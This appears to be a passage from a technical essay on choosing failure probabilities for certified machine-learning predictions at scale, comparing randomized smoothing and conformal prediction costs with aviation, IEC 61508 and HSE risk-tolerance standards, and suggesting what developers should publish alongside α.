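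For conformal prediction, the only realistic target is one failure a day. It requires at least 10 million labelled examples, which is the number of queries the system answers in a day. At one minute per example, 83 people could label them in a year. If the true answer becomes known anyway for one query in a hundred, the operator could collect the examples in 100 days. A target of ten failures in two years would require one labelled example for every ten queries the system ever answers, and a 99% chance of no failures would require a hundred examples for every query.

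If failures are visible and independent, three days of traffic without a failure would be enough to establish, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is at most 10⁻⁷. Confirming a rate of 1.4 × 10⁻¹² would take 300 times the system's lifetime traffic, so the operator would have to rely on the proof and its assumptions.

### Spending δ over time

The operator can divide δ unequally among the queries. Suppose that 1% of the queries concern medicines and that failures on the others are harmless. The operator can then allocate all of δ to the 73 million queries about medicines, setting α to about 1.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ for each, and leave α at 0.001 for the rest. This works only if the system reliably identifies queries about medicines, because any it misclassifies get the weaker guarantee.

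An equal division also requires the operator to know N. If traffic turns out twice as high as expected, the limit on the chance of any failure rises from 1% to 2%. An operator who sees traffic double after a year has used half of δ and can divide the other half equally among the 7.3 billion queries now expected in the second year, which allows each query a failure probability of 6.8 × 10⁻¹³.

If N is unknown, the operator can give query number t the allowance

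α_t = 6δ/(π²t²).

The sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … equals π²/6, so the allowances never add up to more than δ, however long the system runs. But this schedule gives 61% of δ to the first query and 94% to the first ten. With δ = 0.01, the first certificate could have a 0.6% chance of being false, six times the usual research value. By query 7.3 billion, α has fallen to 1.1 × 10⁻²², which requires 731,000 noisy copies per query. Conformal prediction would need about 164 million labelled examples by the thousandth query.

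Counting days works better than counting queries. The operator gives day t the allowance 6δ/(π²t²) and divides it by the maximum number of queries the system will accept that day. With a maximum of 10 million queries, α is 6.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ on the first day and 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁵ on the last day. The last day's α requires 498,000 copies.

The doubling schedule that Voráček uses inside a single certificate also works here, and it needs no daily maximum. The operator puts query 1 in the first block, queries 2 and 3 in the second, queries 4 to 7 in the third, and keeps doubling the block size. Block k gets δ/(k(k + 1)), shared equally among its queries. Query 7.3 billion falls in block 33, where α is about 2.1 × 10⁻¹⁵ and each query needs 489,000 copies, about a quarter more than if the operator had known N from the start.

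The schedule is more efficient inside a certificate than across queries. The procedure can skip most of the updates, since a confidence interval computed after 1,000 noisy copies is still valid at 1,500, but an operator can't skip queries.

### Does a larger service need a smaller α?

If the operator keeps any of the three targets fixed, α must shrink as traffic grows. Whether it should shrink depends partly on how much a smaller α costs. The following model illustrates this with invented prices.

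Suppose that each failure does harm worth H. With smoothing, the number of noisy copies grows with log(1/α), so let each unit of ln(1/α) cost c on every query. If failures happen as often as α permits, the average cost per query is

αH + c ln(1/α).

This is lowest at α = c/H. N doesn't appear, because every additional query brings both its own risk and its own computing bill.

If 100,000 copies cost 0.7 cents, c is about $0.001. With H = $10,000, the best α is 10⁻⁷, which allows 730 failures in two years. Those failures would do $7.3 million of harm, and the copies would cost about $118 million. Cutting the failures from 730 to 10 would take another $31 million of computing. That is about $43,500 for each failure avoided, more than the $10,000 of harm a failure does. For a service ten times as large, the best α would be the same and there would be ten times as many failures.

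With conformal prediction, the operator pays for about 1/α labelled examples once and uses them for every query. If each costs K, the total cost is

K/α + NHα,

which is lowest at α = √(K/(NH)). This does fall as N grows, because a larger service can spread the cost of its labels over more queries. With K = $1 and H = $10,000, the best α for the example system is about 1.2 × 10⁻⁷. The operator would buy 8.5 million labels and expect about 850 misses, and each would cost $8.5 million. For a service a hundred times as large, α would be ten times smaller, but the number of misses would still be ten times higher.

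An operator can also rearrange the smoothing formula as H = c/α to find the cost per failure that a target implies. With the same c, α = 0.001 is right for a failure that costs $1. A target of one failure a day implies a cost of $10,000 per failure, ten failures in two years implies $730,000, and a 99% chance of no failures in two years implies $730 million. If the implied cost seems absurd for the failure in question, the operator has probably chosen the wrong target.

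### What the model leaves out

A smaller α makes conformal sets larger, which makes answers less useful to every user. If each unit of ln(1/α) reduces the value of an answer by one cent, the best α in the conformal example rises from 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ to about 10⁻⁶. More traffic would hardly lower this α, because the loss to users grows with N just as the harm from misses does.

The model also adds up harms, so a thousand failures count as a thousand times as bad as one. They may be worse than that if they cluster and overwhelm the people handling them, or if they destroy trust in the service. If harm grew with the square of the number of failures, the best α for smoothing would fall too, roughly in proportion to 1/√N.

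The formula still works for a single catastrophic failure if someone can put a price on it. A price of $1 billion gives α = 10⁻¹² and up to a 0.7% chance of catastrophe in two years. For a service ten times as large, the chance would be about 7%. An operator who refuses to let the chance grow with the size of the service has to use δ/N, whatever the cost. If the harm is thousands of deaths, many people would also reject any price for H.

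H has to include harm to everyone, including users and bystanders. An operator who bears a tenth of the harm and counts only that share would choose an α ten times too large with smoothing and about three times too large with conformal prediction.

### Totals, personal risk and the alternative

Setting H or δ requires judging which failures are acceptable. People can reasonably disagree about this, and how much their disagreement matters depends on what a failure does. A photo album might harmlessly file a cat under dogs, while a prescription checker might miss a fatal drug interaction. For simplicity, suppose that each system has a million users who each send ten queries a day, that failures are as frequent as α allows, and that every missed interaction kills someone.

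One position is that the total number of people harmed is what matters, since a death is equally bad in a small service and a large one. With α = 0.001, the album misfiles 7.3 million photos in two years. If the annoyance of each error is valued at a penny, the total harm is £73,000, which wouldn't justify spending much on prevention. With α = 10⁻⁷, the prescription checker kills 730 people, and a merit of this position is that it draws attention to that total.

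The usual objection to pricing harms in money is that trivial harms can add up to a tragedy. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, prices deaths when it decides whether a safety measure is worth its cost. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, written for chemical sites and since withdrawn, valued avoiding one statistical death at about £1.65 million in 2008. If a misfiled photo is priced at a penny, 165 million of them would be as bad as one death. Many people would say that no number of misfiled photos could be as bad as a death.

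A second position is that α should be chosen to limit the risk to each person. At α = 0.001, a user of the album finds three or four misfiled photos a year. At α = 10⁻⁷, a user of the prescription checker has a 1 in 2,740 chance of dying from a missed interaction each year, which most people would probably reject. At 1.4 × 10⁻⁹, the chance is 1 in 200,000, which they might accept. On this view, α needs to shrink only when each person sends more queries, not when more people join.

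Primatech's *Understanding Risk Tolerance Criteria* explains why industrial safety engineers consider both individual and group risk. If each worker at a plant has a one in ten chance of being killed each year, a plant with ten workers can expect one death a year. A limit on that total could still leave one worker with an unfair share of the risk, which only a limit on individual risk prevents. An individual limit would also protect patients with a rare condition, because a conformal predictor can fail for them every time and still meet its average guarantee. But a limit on individual risk alone allows any number of deaths if the population is large enough. With a billion users and an individual risk of 1 in 200,000 per year, the prescription checker would kill 5,000 people a year.

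Others would compare the system with what happens without it. If pharmacists miss one fatal interaction in a million checks, they would miss 7,300 in two years. Refusing to use the checker because its errors would lead to 730 deaths would then result in 6,570 more deaths. If pharmacists miss only one in 100 million, using the checker adds 657 deaths. The size of the service doesn't affect whether the checker or the pharmacists are safer. For the album, the alternative may be an unsorted pile of photos, so even α = 0.1 could be an improvement.

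This comparison is easy to misuse. Beating pharmacists doesn't excuse an operator who could cut 730 deaths to 10 by drawing about a quarter more noisy copies. The alternative may also have a different N. If pharmacists could check only 10,000 prescriptions a day, they would miss about seven fatal interactions in two years, compared with the checker's 730. The checker could still be much safer overall, because without it nobody would have checked the other 7.29 billion prescriptions.

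Under all three positions, α = 0.001 is acceptable for the photo album and too high for the prescription checker. They differ on how far below 0.001 α should be. With smoothing, an operator can practically meet the strictest standard, since moving from one failure a day to a 99% chance of none takes only 1.7 times as many copies. With conformal prediction, the same step takes 73,000 times as many labels, so the operator has to choose which position to follow.

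### Aviation's one in a billion

Aviation regulators have been setting such limits since the 1960s. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) ties the permitted probability of a failure to its severity. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) gives these limits for each failure condition, such as the loss of a particular function:

| Severity | Effect on the people on board | Average probability per flight hour, at most about |
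|---|---|---|
| Minor | Some discomfort | 10⁻³ |
| Major | Distress, possibly injuries | 10⁻⁵ |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 10⁻⁷ |
| Catastrophic | Several deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 10⁻⁹ |

The 10⁻⁹ limit came from British regulators certifying Concorde. They estimated that severe accidents happened about once in a million flight hours and that faults in aircraft systems caused a tenth of them, so they allowed 10⁻⁷ per flight hour for all such faults. Checking that total was impractical, so they assumed that an aircraft had at most 100 catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share of 10⁻⁹. The International Federation of Airworthiness reports that European regulators plan to apply the same limit to electric air taxis carrying passengers over cities.

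This is also a Bonferroni correction, but it divides the total by the number of ways to fail, not by the number of flights, so the limit of 10⁻⁹ stays the same however many aircraft are flying. The FAA's qualitative definition does depend on fleet size, because it requires a catastrophic failure to be so improbable that nobody expects it to happen during the whole operational life of all aircraft of that type.

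A failure that is very rare per flight hour can still be likely over the life of a large fleet. A thousand aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year for 25 years log 75 million hours. At 10⁻⁹ per hour, a particular catastrophic failure has about a 7% chance of happening in that time. With ten thousand aircraft, the chance is 53%, and it would be hard to call the failure unexpected.

The FAA doesn't accept a calculated failure probability of 10⁻⁹ on its own. A design that meets this number still doesn't comply if experience shows that the failure can happen. No single fault may cause a catastrophe, whatever its calculated probability, unless the fault needs extremely rare conditions or is physically implausible. An AI developer whose safety case consisted only of a very small α would not meet this standard.

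### Why an hour is not a query

IEC 61508, a standard from the International Electrotechnical Commission, covers electronic safety functions, such as a valve that opens when the pressure in a tank gets too high. It has four safety integrity levels, of which level 4 is the strictest, and two scales for limiting failures. Lundteigen and Rausand explain in *Demand Modes and Performance Measures for Reliability* that a function needed less than once a year has a limit per demand, meaning each time it has to act. A function needed more often has a limit per hour.

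*IEC 61508 Modes of Operation, Bernoulli- and Poisson-Process Modelling* reproduces both scales. The failure probability per demand must be below 0.1 at level 1 and below 10⁻⁴ at level 4, and the failure rate per hour must be below 10⁻⁵ at level 1 and below 10⁻⁸ at level 4. Under the standard, no one can claim less than 10⁻⁵ per demand or 10⁻⁹ per hour. All three targets for the example system are far below the per-demand limit.

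To get from one scale to the other, an engineer needs to know how often demands occur. *Omron's Does The Mode Of Operation Affect How The Safety Integrity Level Is Determined?* reprints the IEC's formula for functions that are rarely needed:

hazard rate = demand rate × probability of failure on demand.

The same multiplication gives the failure rate of the example system, which answers about 417,000 queries an hour. An α of 10⁻⁹ permits a failure every 100 days, or 4.2 × 10⁻⁴ per hour, about 40 times too many even for level 1. Aviation's limit is 10⁻⁹ per hour, not per query, and matching it would require an α of 2.4 × 10⁻¹⁵. Even the strictest target in the example, 1.4 × 10⁻¹², permits 5.7 × 10⁻⁷ failures per hour, in the range of level 2.

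That calculation counts failures per hour across the whole service. If each user spends 20 minutes a day on their ten queries, they send 30 queries per hour of use, and α = 10⁻⁹ allows 3 × 10⁻⁸ failures per hour of use. The same α therefore allows a failure rate 417,000 times aviation's limit per hour of the whole service, or 30 times the limit per hour of one person's use. Neither hour is quite comparable with a flight hour, because one failure in flight can kill everyone on board.

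Even the limits per demand measure something different from α. *IEC 61508 Modes of Operation, Bernoulli- and Poisson-Process Modelling* points out that the standard defines them as the average share of time a function is unavailable, for example because a valve has rusted shut. When software fails, it is usually still available but gives a wrong result, and a false certificate is this kind of failure.

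The formula is also valid only if the safety function fails independently of the system it protects. Butler and Finelli thought nobody could justify that kind of assumption for two programs. If a filter and a language model share blind spots, a filter that misses one in 10,000 dangerous answers during testing might miss one in ten of those the model actually gives.

### Who decides what is tolerable

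Engineers who apply IEC 61508 start from a tolerable risk and choose the safety level that achieves it. *Overview of IEC 61508 & Functional Safety* (IEC, 2022) defines tolerable risk as risk that people accept in a given context, "based on the current values of society". In one of its examples, a safety function prevents 79 out of 80 accidents, so an accident that would kill one person every ten years happens only once every 800 years. If society tolerated one death in 800 years from the example system, and each failure caused a death, α would have to be about 3.4 × 10⁻¹³.

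Britain's approach to setting such a figure grew out of the public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station. According to HSE, Sir Frank Layfield's 1986 report recommended that HSE publish guidelines on tolerable risk and base them on public opinion. HSE later extended the approach beyond nuclear power, and its *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* took account of more than 150 responses to a public discussion document.

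The guidance on chemical sites sorts risks into three regions. An operator has to reduce an intolerable risk almost regardless of cost. A broadly acceptable risk requires little more than good practice. For a risk between these two, the operator has to reduce it until any further measure would cost grossly more than the harm it prevents. The guidance covers both individual and societal risk, but HSE's policy was not to enforce reductions when only societal risk was high.

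"Grossly" makes this stricter than the cost model, in which spending stops when a measure costs as much as it saves. For risks close to intolerable, HSE mentions a suggested upper limit of ten times what the measure saves. Suppose that every failure causes a death, that HSE's £1.65 million is the right price, and that c is £0.001. The cost model then gives α = 6 × 10⁻¹⁰ and about four expected deaths in two years. The factor of ten lowers α to 6 × 10⁻¹¹ and expected deaths to 0.4.

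HSE also had to decide whether one accident that kills a hundred people is worse than a hundred accidents that kill one each. After research cast doubt on formulas that gave extra weight to large accidents, HSE preferred to use the expected number of deaths. An operator who does the same can calculate expected deaths by multiplying Nα by the average number of deaths per failure, even if failures cluster.

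Under the guidance, operators are asked what more they could do to reduce the risk and why they haven't done it. An operator who uses smoothing can always draw more copies, and each tenfold cut in α takes only about 33,000 more per query. Anyone who keeps α at 0.001 for a grave failure would therefore struggle to explain why they haven't lowered it. An operator who uses conformal prediction has a good reason if a lower α would require 730 billion labels, but may then have to use a different method or have people check the riskiest answers.

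### What to publish beside α

The public can learn very little about a deployed system from α alone. A developer should also state N, the period it covers, and what counts as a query. Outsiders often can't work these out, as the outdated prompt count for ChatGPT shows.

The developer should publish Nα as well as α, since few readers will calculate it themselves. It should also say whether the limit holds for every query or only on average, and give the size of the calibration set if there is one. If the developer promises no failures, it should also state δ.

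The developer should then describe how failures at each level of severity affect people. A total of 730 failures could mean 730 misfiled photos or 730 missed drug interactions. As the FAA asks of aircraft manufacturers, the developer should also list and justify the assumptions behind the numbers, including the assumption that future queries will resemble the calibration data.

The last thing to report is how someone would notice a failure and what would happen next. Aircraft designers have to eliminate significant hidden faults as far as practical, and they schedule regular checks for those that remain. The interval between checks matters for AI systems too. If a service stores a faulty answer and gives it to 1,000 people a day, about 15,000 people on average will receive it before a monthly check catches it, or about 180,000 before a yearly check does.

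For the example system with smoothing, such a statement could be short. The developer expects to issue 7.3 billion certificates in two years, each false with probability at most 10⁻⁷, so the expected number of false ones is at most 730. A false certificate could let an altered picture past a filter, and a moderator can remove the picture after a complaint. Users can't recognize a false certificate, so the developer recomputes 10,000 of them every month with fresh noise and ten times as many copies. At a rate of 10⁻⁷, this check would almost never find a false one, but it could reveal a bug that produced many.
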